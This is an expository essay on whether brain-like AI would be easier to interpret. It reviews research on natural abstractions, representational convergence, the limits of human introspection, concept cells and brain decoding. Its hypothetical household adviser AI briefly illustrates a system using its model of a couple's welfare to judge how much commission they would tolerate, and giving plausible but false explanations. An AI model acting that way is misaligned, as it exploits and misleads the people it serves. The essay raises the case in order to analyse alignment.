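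These gaps matter because Wentworth wanted to apply the hypothesis to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. People care about things like trees and other people, which nobody knows how to define in terms of particles. He argued that the hypothesis, if true, would "dramatically simplify" alignment because people could specify their goals in concepts that the AI also had. As a step toward this, he proposed an "abstraction thermometer", a tool that would find the natural abstractions in any environment and present them in a standard form. Researchers could use its output to check what a trained system had learned.

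In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023) formalized several of the program's results but criticized its progress, methods and relevance to alignment. The program's relevance to alignment depends largely on how unique the abstractions are. If there is only one good way to summarize the world, a person who finds the AI's summary of something has probably found the human one. If there are many useful ways, the AI may still contain the human concepts, but people would have to pick them out from many similar ones.

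Even a perfectly readable world model would solve only part of the problem. The adviser could have an accurate concept of the couple's welfare, stored in a known place, and use it to work out how much commission they would tolerate. Knowing where the concept is stored would help people look for such uses, but the system's goals would still need separate attention.

### Concepts that don't qualify

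One objection is that few human concepts are as tidy as temperature. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that a natural latent doesn't always exist. An exact one requires two parts of the world that always agree on some value and are otherwise unrelated. Debt doesn't meet this standard. A family's bank statements and letters from lenders may each reveal what it owes, but both also reflect its income and address, so knowing the debt doesn't make them independent.

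The theorem requires less than this suggests. The proof of the "if" half uses mediation only for Bob's latent, not for Alice's. If the statements and the letters each reveal the debt, then any latent that fully explains how they are related must also determine the debt, just as the bias of the coin determined the median. So Bob's model contains enough information to work out what the family owes. It may still have no separate concept of debt, just as a map contains the distance between any two towns without listing it.

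Wentworth and Lorell also give reasons to expect minds to single out natural latents where they exist. A natural latent is the smallest summary that accounts for the relation between the parts, so a system that can pass on only a little information will tend to pass on that summary. They add that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples, so babies must do nearly all the work of finding possible meanings before they hear the word. This is good evidence that people share concepts before they share words. It is weaker evidence that those concepts come from the world, because babies also have similar brains and needs.

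### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Experiments can test whether very different systems converge. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are approaching a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. The hypothesis compares pictures and text to those shadows because both come from the same world.

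Their main test used 1,024 images from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model turned each image into a list of numbers, and a language model did the same with each caption. For each image, Huh and colleagues found the ten images that the vision model placed closest to it. They then found the ten captions that the language model placed closest to that image's caption, and counted how many of the neighbors matched:

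score = average over all pairs of |N_image ∩ N_text| / 10

For example, the lighthouse scores 0.2 if two of the ten photos nearest to its photo have captions that are among the ten nearest to its caption. Every layer of one model was compared with every layer of the other, and the highest score was kept.

Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score reached only 0.16. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but more than eight in ten neighbors still differed between the models. Huh and colleagues left open whether this is strong alignment with noise or poor alignment.

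They also offered an argument for why convergence should happen. Certain learners represent observations so that the similarity of a and b approximates

log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))]

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If every event had exactly one picture and exactly one caption, these probabilities would be the same for pictures as for captions, and both learners would arrive at the same similarities. Like the theorem about Alice and Bob, this argument gets agreement between models from agreement about the data. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions raised the score.

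Most of this work compares machines with other machines. In the most direct comparison with people, Huh and colleagues worked out how similar colors are from how often they occur near each other in images, and separately from how language models represent color words. Both sets of similarities roughly matched those people perceive.

### What the later tests found

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large models can look more alike than they are. Some similarity scores rise with the number of neurons in a layer even when the representations are unrelated. Taking the highest score from many pairs of layers also favors deep models, because they have more pairs to choose from. To correct for this, they shuffled the data so that images no longer went with their captions, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced.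 After the correction, the correlation with language ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45 for a measure that compares the similarities between all items at once, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They concluded that models converge on which items are neighbors rather than on the overall layout.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) also questioned comparisons based on nearest neighbors. In a set of 1,024 images, the closest match to a photo of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. When they enlarged the set to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model's ten nearest neighbors and a language model's fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the enlarged sets. With more to choose from, a vision model might pick a car in the same pose, while a language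 model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues kept each neighborhood at 1% of the set as the set grew. So the two kinds of model share broad categories and differ mostly in how they arrange items within them. More detailed captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words. The trend with model strength also leveled off for recent language models on tests of reasoning and knowledge, though it partly continued on tests closer to predicting text.

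Researchers still disagree about whether the overall layout converges. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items in each model's space into a single network, using the links with the smallest total length. It found that stronger models increasingly agree on which links belong in the network, but much less on how long the links are. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replied that such a network always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbor. Those links made up about 88% of the ones that models shared, so the new measure mostly repeats the old nearest-neighbor measure. The paper also showed that the correction used by Gröger and colleagues can remove a real trend, and it treats convergence of the overall layout as an open question.

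The finding that has held up best is that models share broad groupings with people. This would help a researcher guess at labels, but not enough to trust those labels in detail. The household adviser might group debts together much as the couple would and still subdivide them in ways neither partner would recognize.

Some results on translation are more encouraging. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha et al., 2025) showed how to translate between the spaces of different text models without any matched examples. The method recovered information about diseases from patient records using only the lists of numbers that an unknown model had produced. If people can read one model's space, a translation might let them read another's. But these lists summarize documents, and knowing what a document is about is much easier than following what a system does with it. *Platonic Representations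 in the Human Brain* (2026) applied the same idea to people and recovered a shared space directly from recordings of their brains.

None of these scores establishes what a representation is about. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models' representations align but finds no good reason to conclude that they are converging on reality itself. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) connects the issue to the disjunction problem in philosophy. Suppose a pattern in someone's brain becomes active when they see a horse or a cow on a dark night. The pattern might mean "horse", in which case the cow triggers it by mistake, or it might mean "horse or cow at night", in which case there is no mistake. Correlations fit both readings equally well. So even if two models' patterns matched perfectly, a researcher might still not know how to label them.

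### Whether concepts come from the world or the mind

If concepts come from the world, human-like cognition does little to help minds share them. AlphaZero's discovery of king safety without human games supports this, as does a result from chemistry. Imperial College London's *Imperial study finds AI models share a common "language" for materials* reports that seven independently trained models of how atoms interact all arranged the elements in the same periodic pattern, whatever their architecture or training data. The agreement between vision and language models is weaker evidence, because people chose what to photograph and what to write about it, and may have built their own concepts into both. Huh and colleagues add that AI developers often aim for human-like reasoning, which could produce convergence even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

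Other concepts come from the limits and needs of the mind that uses them. A weed is a plant growing where somebody doesn't want it, so a plant's chemistry doesn't determine whether it is a weed. An AI that didn't care about gardens would have no reason of its own to distinguish weeds from other plants. It might learn the distinction anyway, since human wishes are part of the world it has to predict, and training on gardening books would teach it what people call a weed. But it would then have the concept as a fact about gardeners, and might sort plants by something else when making its own decisions.

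The evidence so far suggests that physical concepts, and perhaps broad categories, come more from the world than from the mind that learns them. The mind may matter more for finer distinctions, where the tests of 2026 found the least agreement, and for concepts like "weed" that depend on what people want. Brain-like AI could help most with sharing these concepts, but it would have to reproduce human needs and limits as well as the way people learn.

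## What people can report about their own thinking

People use many of their own concepts without being able to say how. These concepts are human by definition, because people have human needs and limits and learn in a human way. This suggests that sharing a mind's concepts is not enough to read it.

For example, English speakers say "big brown box" rather than "brown big box", but few could explain why. Scontras (2026) describes the same preference in Tagalog, which is unrelated to English. In Arabic and Vietnamese, where adjectives follow the noun, speakers prefer the mirror image, "box brown big". In all these languages, the less subjective adjective goes closer to the noun. People may disagree about whether a box is big, but they mostly agree about whether it is brown. Scontras thinks this order helps listeners, who narrow down the possible boxes from the noun outward and are less likely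 to make a mistake if they start with the adjective people agree on more.

Linguists in Scontras's lab established this pattern by collecting judgments from many speakers, searching text in dozens of languages and simulating hundreds of thousands of conversations. Subjectivity is the best predictor of the order in English, according to *On the grammatical source of adjective ordering preferences*, though shorter adjectives also tend to come first. Most native speakers follow the pattern without realizing it, as The Conversation's *Beware the bad big wolf* points out. Philosophers call this tacit knowledge, which people can use but can't put into words.

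The objection to the argument for brain-like AI is that people can generally use concepts without being able to report how their minds process or represent them. A speaker applies the concepts of size and color correctly, but can't say how the mind ranks them when ordering adjectives, let alone which neurons represent them.

Grammar may be a special case, because speakers order words automatically. People might know more about choices they make deliberately, such as which home to rent or whom to hire.

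### Guessing at one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices. In their view, people explain what they did by picking a plausible cause, based on a general theory about what usually causes that kind of behavior. The explanation is right only when the theory happens to fit.

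In one experiment, 81 students memorized a list of word pairs and then did a word association task. Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon", for example, were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such cues, learning the related pairs doubled the frequency of the target answers from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. But these reports had little relation to the actual influence. For some words nobody reported an effect, and for others the number of students who reported one was more than twice the number the researchers estimated had been influenced.

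Some of the students' explanations may still have been true. If 10% would have given the target answer anyway, then about half of those who gave it after learning the pair didn't need the cue, and one of them may really have thought of Tide because of his mother. The rest answered that way because of the cue, but the data can't identify them.

In another study, 52 passersby judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, nearly everyone denied it.

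Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious influences on decision making*, object that position may not have been the cause. People may have inspected the stockings from left to right, in which case the order of inspection could have produced the result and the denials would be correct. This is a fair defense of the denials, but explanations that appeal to a better knit or weave would still be wrong, because the stockings didn't differ in either. Sher and Winkielman (2014) agree that poor measures of awareness limit this kind of evidence, but they think Newell and Shanks understate the case for unconscious influence.

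If people explain themselves by applying common theories, as Nisbett and Wilson proposed, then someone who knows only the outline of the situation should give the same explanations. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by asking women to read a long job application from a would-be counselor at a crisis center. The researchers varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent grades and had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then said how much each fact had affected each rating. A separate group of observers, who never saw the application, guessed how such facts would affect their own judgments.

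For ratings of intelligence, the readers' reports correlated 0.94 with the true effects, and the observers' guesses correlated 0.98. For the other ratings, the readers' reports were close to useless, with correlations of −0.31 for liking, 0.14 for sympathy and 0.11 for flexibility. The observers made similar mistakes, and their guesses correlated between 0.77 and 0.99 with the readers' reports. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same theories, which are accurate for intelligence because everyone learns what is supposed to count as a sign of it.

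This is their most interesting result, but the design is weak. Each correlation compares averages for only five facts. Each woman read only one version of the application, so nobody could measure how the spilled coffee had affected her individually. A few women with unusual reactions could have described them perfectly without changing the averages much. Critics who reanalyzed the data found signs that the women did have some access to their own reasoning. *Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) adds that agreement between readers and observers can't show that the readers didn't look inward, because a reader who did and an observer with a good theory would both give the right answer. It also argues that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed earlier research selectively, and that participants may have been responding to hints about what the experimenters wanted.

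Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can learn little from their results about how often people are wrong in daily life. They also admitted that their predictions about what would influence the participants were generally no better than the participants' reports. They learned what had influenced people by comparing groups, which the participants couldn't do.

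### Defending a choice one didn't make

Comparing groups doesn't show whether any particular person's explanation is wrong. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) addressed this problem in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice.

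Participants noticed the switch at the time in 46 of 354 trials, or 13%. Counting every form of detection, including those that came out in an interview afterward, they detected no more than 26% of the switches. They did somewhat better with unlimited time to choose, but still noticed at most 27% on the spot, even when the faces looked quite different. Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Similarly, in Hall (2010), people noticed no more than a third of switches in taste and smell overall, and no more than half even when the flavors were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

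People who missed a switch explained a choice they hadn't made. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been switched found these explanations as confident, detailed and emotional as explanations of real choices. Some explanations referred to features that only the wrong face had, as when someone who had chosen a blonde cited the dark hair of the woman in the photograph they were given. Others still reflected the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman praised her smile.

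The experiment shows that people can make up a fluent, confident explanation on the spot, but not that they also do this when nobody has switched anything. Johansson and colleagues mention that possibility as a radical reading of their results but draw no conclusion about the mechanism. The choice between two strangers' faces also matters little to most people, who may forget which one they picked.

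People miss fewer switches when they have help describing their choices. *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?* (Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues, 2013) reports a repeat of the procedure in which an expert helped participants describe some of their choices. With this help, participants detected 80% of the switches. The researchers take this as evidence that people can learn to access their decision processes. That may be too strong, because someone could detect a switch just by remembering the face they chose better, without knowing any more about why it appealed to them.

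### Knowing how one chose a home

The best evidence for self-report comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), which studied choices in which people weigh several attributes of each option, such as the size of a home and the quality of its kitchen. What people say about such choices is hard to check because researchers must find out how they really made them. Morris and colleagues had each participant make 100 choices and inferred the process from the pattern.

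Each choice was between two homes to rent, or in one study two movies, described in a table with nine attributes. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to describe it later. The simplest model of such a choice gives each option a value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is the option's score on one attribute, scaled from 0 to 1, and each w is the weight that the person gives to that attribute. The person picks the option with the higher value. But many people simplify. Some look at a single attribute, some give every attribute they care about the same weight, and some only count which option is better on each attribute without considering by how much.

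Researchers can tell these methods apart because they can lead to different choices. Suppose a person gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.1 for its kitchen, and Home B scores 0.4 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen. Home A is worth 0.695 and Home B 0.5, so the person picks A. Someone who weighted both attributes equally would pick B, because its scores add up to 1.4 and A's add up to 1.0. After 100 choices, the researchers could estimate each person's weights and the method that person had most likely used.

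Participants then rated how much they had cared about each attribute and said whether they had used each shortcut. For each participant, Morris and colleagues correlated the nine reported weights with the nine estimated ones. They also checked whether the participant had identified the best-fitting method, which would happen about 17% of the time by guessing.

| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Movies |
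|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation of reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Correct method reported | 35% | 36% | 47% |

People therefore knew a good deal about what had mattered to them, though more than half were wrong about the method they had used to choose. Morris and colleagues described the study of homes to 147 decision scientists, who predicted an average correlation of 0.44 between the weights people reported and the weights their choices implied. The actual correlations were far higher. The scientists also predicted that 36% of people would describe their method correctly, which was about right.

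Accurate reports could still come from guesswork, as Nisbett and Wilson had argued. They had proposed that a report should count as awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's. Morris and colleagues applied a demanding version of this test, in which they showed each observer all of one participant's choices and paid observers for accuracy. The observers' average correlations were about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, which were 0.17 and 0.25 lower than the participants' own. The participants evidently knew something about their choices that a stranger didn't learn from seeing them. They may have relied on memories of earlier choices rather than introspection, but people with more experience of choosing homes or movies were no more accurate.

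The study made self-report easier because the table named every attribute, which gave participants the vocabulary for their answers. People choosing a real home don't have such a table, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of attributes that are less explicit. The study also didn't test whether people can detect influences that weren't in the table, such as an option's place on the screen. Nisbett and Wilson studied that kind of influence, so both sets of results can be right. People seem to know fairly well how much they cared about the things they were considering, but much less about influences they wouldn't think to consider.

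Accuracy also ranged from near perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as insightful were not reliably more accurate. A listener therefore can't judge a report's accuracy by how sure the speaker is.

### Thoughts, reasons and neurons

Someone deciding with a partner whether to sell their house might say, "I'm thinking about the mortgage," and later, "I agreed to sell because the debt worried me more than losing the garden." Neither statement describes how the person's brain represents debt.

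Statements about what someone is thinking are usually the most trustworthy. Even Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to, and know more than observers do about their own feelings and plans. But people easily mistake the contents of their thinking for the process that produced them. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and swing it. Most people found it only after the experimenter casually set a cord swinging, but fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, reported an image of monkeys swinging from trees, which may well have occurred to the professor but doesn't explain how the solution arose.

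People can often report which considerations affected their decisions, as the study of homes found, but they miss influences such as a memorized word pair. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical article on the stocking study, argues that skeptics have confused the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. On this view, a shopper could describe her deliberation correctly without knowing what set it off. The distinction is useful for judging introspection, but a couple deciding whether to trust some advice would also care about its causes, such as whether the order in which the adviser read their documents changed its recommendation.

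None of these experiments suggests that people can report how their brains encode anything. Aristotle had many concepts even though he thought that the brain served to cool the blood. The weights in the study of homes don't help identify the encoding, because very different circuits could all give size a weight of 0.75. Morris and colleagues themselves doubt that people have access to lower-level details, such as whether the evidence for an option leaks away as the brain accumulates it.

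Under the three conditions for readability, people fully share their own concepts but can't locate any of them. They can follow some of their own reasoning, but only in summary and with gaps they don't notice.

### What an outsider can find out

Researchers can sometimes discover what people can't report about their own thinking. Linguists worked out the rule for adjectives although speakers couldn't state it, and Nisbett and Wilson detected the effect of the word pairs although the students overlooked it. They had data from many people or many choices, which introspection couldn't have supplied. They found regularities in behavior rather than the brain's code, but neuroscientists can use instruments to look for that code.

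An AI is in some ways easier to study than a person. Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different groups of students, because a student who has learned "ocean–moon" can't unlearn it. Engineers can run the same household adviser twice on the same file, changing only the order of the documents, and see whether the advice changes. They can also record every activation while it runs. But these advantages come from the adviser being software, and would be the same if its design were not based on the brain at all.

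The objection defeats the assumption that being the same kind of mind gives people access to the code. People can't read their own brains, so having a human brain can't be what would let them read a machine that resembles one. Supporters of brain-like AI can still say that people understand one another well enough in daily life, which is close to the argument from familiarity in the neuroscientists' roadmap. The job application study suggests how that understanding may work. The observers predicted the readers' explanations well because both groups held the same theories about what influences people, and both groups were wrong when those theories were wrong. If a brain-like adviser explained itself in the same way, its reasons for selling the house would sound right to the couple because they would have guessed much the same reasons themselves, and they would find it hard to notice when the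 explanation was false.

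## Reading concepts from the human brain

Neuroscientists have spent decades trying to read people's neurons with electrodes and scanners. Their results are directly relevant to the argument for brain-like AI, because if human-like cognition makes concepts readable, the concepts in human brains should be readable.

### Concept cells

When drugs fail to control a person's epilepsy, surgeons sometimes implant thin electrodes deep in the brain for about a week to find where the seizures start. Fine wires at the electrodes' tips can record single neurons firing, and many patients agree to look at pictures during that time.

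In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) recorded from the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory, in eight such patients. Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, animals and objects, six times each. The researchers worked out which pictures had made a neuron fire, and within hours they showed the patient three to eight different pictures of each of those people or things.

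In one patient, a neuron fired about five times, on average, after each of seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston, and hardly at all after any other picture. In another patient, a neuron responded to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, and her written name, but not to other people dressed as Catwoman. Her face and her written name look nothing alike, so this neuron evidently responded to her identity rather than her appearance. Neuroscientists call such neurons concept cells. They are the closest thing in the brain to a concept with a specific location, and they appear monosemantic.

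Most of the recorded cells showed no such clear pattern. The wires picked up 993 "units", each either one neuron or several that the researchers couldn't tell apart. Of these, 132 responded to at least one picture, 51 responded consistently to different pictures of the same thing, and 8 responded to both a person and that person's name.

Researchers can test only a few cells in each patient. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) explains that surgeons place the electrodes where the patient's treatment requires them, and that a half-hour session allows about 100 pictures. The researchers favor pictures of things the patient knows well, including relatives, because the recorded neurons respond more to them. Many of these neurons also rarely fire. One wire recorded 17,439 spikes in 16 minutes, and only about 1% came from a neuron that responded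 to the Taj Mahal.

Because patients saw so few pictures, a cell that responded only to Jennifer Aniston may also respond to many things they weren't shown. Quian Quiroga and colleagues thought this likely because they had so quickly found pictures that cells responded to. Suppose a patient can recognize 10,000 people and things, and each neuron responds to just one of them. A set of 100 pictures would then have a 1% chance of including the one a given neuron responds to, but more than one in eight recorded units responded to at least one picture. The choice of familiar pictures explains part of this gap, but probably not all of it.

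### Neurons that respond to combinations

In other parts of the brain, single neurons are harder to label. *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (Rigotti et al., 2013) analyzed recordings of neurons in the monkey prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions. During the recordings, the monkeys had to remember two objects and the order in which they appeared. Many neurons responded to combinations, such as a particular object during a particular version of the task.

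A simple formula shows why this makes labeling difficult. Let x be 1 if the monkey sees a flower and 0 otherwise, and let y be 1 in one version of the task and 0 in the other. The neuron's firing rate is

r = a + bx + cy + dxy

If d is zero, researchers can measure the effects of the flower and the task separately and add them. Otherwise, the effect of the flower depends on the task, so they have to test the combinations. Ten such yes-or-no factors have 1,024 combinations, far more than anyone can show a patient in half an hour.

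Mixing is useful to the brain. A neuron that only adds up weighted inputs can't detect "exactly one of x and y" from x and y alone, but it can if another neuron supplies the product xy. If x and y are each 0 or 1, x + y − 2xy is 1 only when exactly one of them is 1. When the monkeys made mistakes, their neurons represented fewer distinct combinations, which suggests that the mixing helped them do the task. *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches*, a 2022 review, adds that the weights vary from cell to cell, so the neurons don't fall into neat categories that researchers could name.

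Concept cells and mixed selectivity are compatible, since the evidence for them comes mainly from different brain regions. But mixed selectivity is common in the prefrontal cortex, which decisions depend on heavily, and this makes decisions harder to follow.

### Turning brain scans into sentences

Researchers can avoid labeling individual neurons by reading patterns across the whole brain. The best-known example is a language decoder that Tang, LeBel and colleagues at the University of Texas published in 2023. It worked in four steps:

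1. Three people each listened to 16 hours of spoken stories in an fMRI scanner, which measures changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of brain called voxels.
2. A language model turned the words of the stories into lists of numbers, f. For each voxel v, the researchers used linear regression to find weights wᵥ, so that wᵥ·f predicted how that voxel responded.
3. When a person heard a new story, a language model proposed many ways in which the text might begin or continue.
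4. For each candidate text s, the decoder predicted the scan that s should produce and compared it with the real one. It kept the best candidates and went back to step 3.

In simplified form, the decoder looked for the text that minimized

Σᵥ (rᵥ − wᵥ·f(s))²

where rᵥ is the actual response of voxel v. It therefore guessed and checked instead of translating the scan directly. This was necessary because blood oxygen rises and falls over about ten seconds, during which a storyteller may say more than 20 words, so each scan blurs many words together.

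In an example from NIH's *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a participant heard "I don't have my driver's license yet", and the decoder produced "she has not even started to learn to drive yet". The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, which is the number of words that must be changed, added or removed to recover the original, divided by the number of words in the original. The driving example scores 9/7, or 129%, although it preserves much of the meaning. For this reason, the researcher Andy Matuschak calls the decoder's 92–94% error rate across whole stories misleading. The decoder could also identify which of five short stories a person was imagining, and it produced rough descriptions of silent films.

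A decoder trained on one person failed on another. Participants could also defeat their own decoder by naming animals or telling themselves a different story while they listened.

Converting one person's brain responses into another's partly fixes the failure of decoders between people. Tang and Huth (2024), in *Semantic decoding across participants and stimulus modalities*, played the same stories or silent movies to three people and learned a linear formula that predicted one person's brain responses from another's. This let them convert a new person's scans for use with a decoder trained on somebody else. With 70 minutes of shared stories, the converted scans gave results 9.2 standard deviations above chance, and with silent movies 8.3. A decoder trained on ten hours of the person's own scans reached 15.3. People evidently represent meanings similarly enough for a linear conversion to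 preserve much of the gist, but the finer detail is more personal. Consistent with this, *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants* (2025) found that recording more from each person helped a decoder more than recording more people.

### Better decoders and a false lead

Many newer decoders use magnetoencephalography (MEG), which detects the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head and is much faster than fMRI. In *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025) tested a decoding method for MEG and a related technique on 723 people who read or listened to a total of five million words. The method consistently outperformed earlier ones.

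*Removing Timing Shortcuts Improves Non-Invasive Brain-to-Text* (Jayalath and Parker Jones, 2026) found that much of the gain came from word timing and had little to do with the brain. The decoder received a three-second stretch of recording for each word, starting when the word began, and processed all the stretches from a sentence together. Since most words are much shorter than three seconds, neighboring stretches overlapped. The decoder could infer from the overlap how long each word had lasted, which helped identify the word because some words, such as "the", are usually shorter than others, such as "yesterday".

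Jayalath and Parker Jones replaced the recordings with artificial signals that contained no brain activity but overlapped in the same way. The decoder's accuracy on the 50 most common words was 22.0%, compared with 22.3% for real recordings. When it had to treat each stretch of real recording separately, accuracy fell to 9.5%. These predictions were more useful despite their lower accuracy, because they were based on brain activity and improved much more when the researchers combined several recordings of a word and added a language model.

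The strongest results now look like this:

| What the person did | Recording | Word error rate | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listened to sentences | MEG | 65.6%, or 36.6% with five recordings of each word | 92 possible words, with known timings |
| Typed sentences | MEG | 39% on average | 10 hours of recording per person |
| Tried to type while paralyzed | Implanted electrodes | 1.6% for one participant | Each letter assigned to a finger movement |

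The first row comes from Jayalath and Parker Jones. The second comes from *Accurate Decoding of Natural Sentences from Non-Invasive Brain Recordings* (Zhang, Levy and colleagues, 2026). The third is the implant in *Restoring rapid natural bimanual typing with a neuroprosthesis after paralysis* (Jude, Levi-Aharoni and colleagues, 2026). The implant's fastest user typed 22 words per minute, according to Mass General Brigham's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for paralyzed people*.

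These rates aren't directly comparable. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that a decoder may choose among candidates, transcribe exact words or reconstruct a meaning, and that each task needs its own test. Error rates also depend on how brain activity is recorded and what is being decoded. For whole sentences of speech decoded from recordings made outside the head, the best reported error rate is still 88%, according to *Logit Averaging During Training Sets a New State of the Art* (2026).

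The most accurate decoder in the table reads attempted finger movements. A person who tries to type "debt" has already chosen the word, and the implant detects the attempt to press the keys. This could greatly help paralyzed people, but it is more like reading an AI's output than finding its concepts.

### Where the labels come from

Other researchers have tried to find out what particular parts of the brain respond to. Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026), in *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, used scans of eight people who had listened to 200 sentences. They gave the same sentences to a small language model and used a sparse autoencoder to break its activations into about 32,000 features. For each voxel, they searched for a few features that together predicted its response.

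About 18 features per voxel predicted responses nearly as well as the model's full activations. For example, voxels that preferred abstract sentences tended to respond more when a feature for emotions and relationships was active, and 156 of 160 such voxels responded less when a feature for scenery was active. The method also identified a group of voxels that nobody had characterized before, which responded to sentences about people. When the researchers searched more widely, they found the same profile in five of the eight participants, mostly in an area associated with reasoning about other people's minds.

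Guo (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Map Brain-LLM Alignment onto Cortical Semantic Topography*, reports that features for meaning alone achieve 94% of the best predictive performance, with a correlation of 0.285. That correlation accounts for only about 8% of the variation in brain responses, although some of the rest is noise in the scans. *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* warns that weak methods and overlooked confounds can also produce apparent matches, as the timing of words did for the decoder.

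In both kinds of study, the labels come from material that people already understand. Tang's decoder learned from stories whose words were known, and Lepori's team labeled features by reading the texts that activated them most. Labeling can still be tricky. One feature that helped predict many voxels reflected how many tokens, or word fragments, the language model needed for a sentence. Rare words take more tokens, so the voxels may have been responding to difficult vocabulary.

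Labels for concept cells can also depend on what the patient believes. One unit in the 2005 study fired for both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, and the patient thought both buildings were the Sydney Opera House. The researchers could make sense of the response because the patient could name what was in the pictures. Otherwise, the unit might have looked like a cell for a certain style of architecture.

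This kind of help isn't possible with a concept that has no name. Suppose a loan officer has learned to recognize households that miss a payment soon after moving, but has never put this into words. Pictures of celebrities wouldn't reveal the concept. A language decoder might return "they are careless with money", which is fluent but wrong, because the decoder selects from sentences that its language model generates. A longer sentence could describe the concept correctly, but current decoders are too imprecise to distinguish it from many similar ones.

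Researchers can find a pattern before they have a name for it, as Lepori's team did with the voxels for people and others did with AlphaZero's chess concepts. The voxels were easier to interpret because features with familiar labels happened to predict them. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their interpretations are limited to the features in their autoencoder. They also found that voxels mostly followed the broadest features, perhaps because each voxel's signal averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons and loses finer distinctions.

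### Does the brain's readability justify optimism?

Quintin Pope, an AI alignment researcher, thinks the brain is already readable enough to be encouraging. In the 1960s, investigators with crude tools and little theory implanted electrodes in patients and found places where a small current was so rewarding that patients would press a button repeatedly to receive it. Pope concludes that the brain must be much more interpretable than the artificial networks of his own time. He thinks engineers with better tools should be able to deliberately build something more readable than what evolution produced by accident, though he doesn't expect neuroscientists' methods to transfer directly.

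One critic replied that the electrodes had found something that only almost matched a human concept, and that the difference could be disastrous if people relied on such a reading to control a superhuman AI. The critic accepted the argument as a reason to think that models could become as interpretable as people. But even this might not be enough for alignment. A brain scan might help you identify the one person in ten who shares your values, but if none of the ten does, a surgeon won't learn from the scan how to give one of them your values.

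The example also shows more about steering the brain than about reading it. An investigator who finds the right place to stimulate can make a patient want more current without learning what else the patient wants, or why.

Someone who had spent years studying the brain defended a version of Pope's view based on modularity, the division of a system into parts with separate jobs. For example, the substantia nigra, a small region that helps control movement, has the same location and much the same function in everyone, and even in other species. The brain's long-distance wiring is also largely fixed before birth, so a function can't easily move elsewhere. On this view, people couldn't hide their fear from an observer with electrodes by shifting it to another part of the brain, whereas the same function can end up in a different place each time an artificial network is trained.

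Others objected that the cortex is much less specialized than the substantia nigra, and that animals with more of this flexible tissue tend to be smarter. The defender answered that people overestimate how flexible the cortex is, since recovery after a stroke depends mostly on tissue at the edge of the damage. Another objection was that ordinary artificial networks also have fixed wiring, yet can do very different things when only their connection strengths change.

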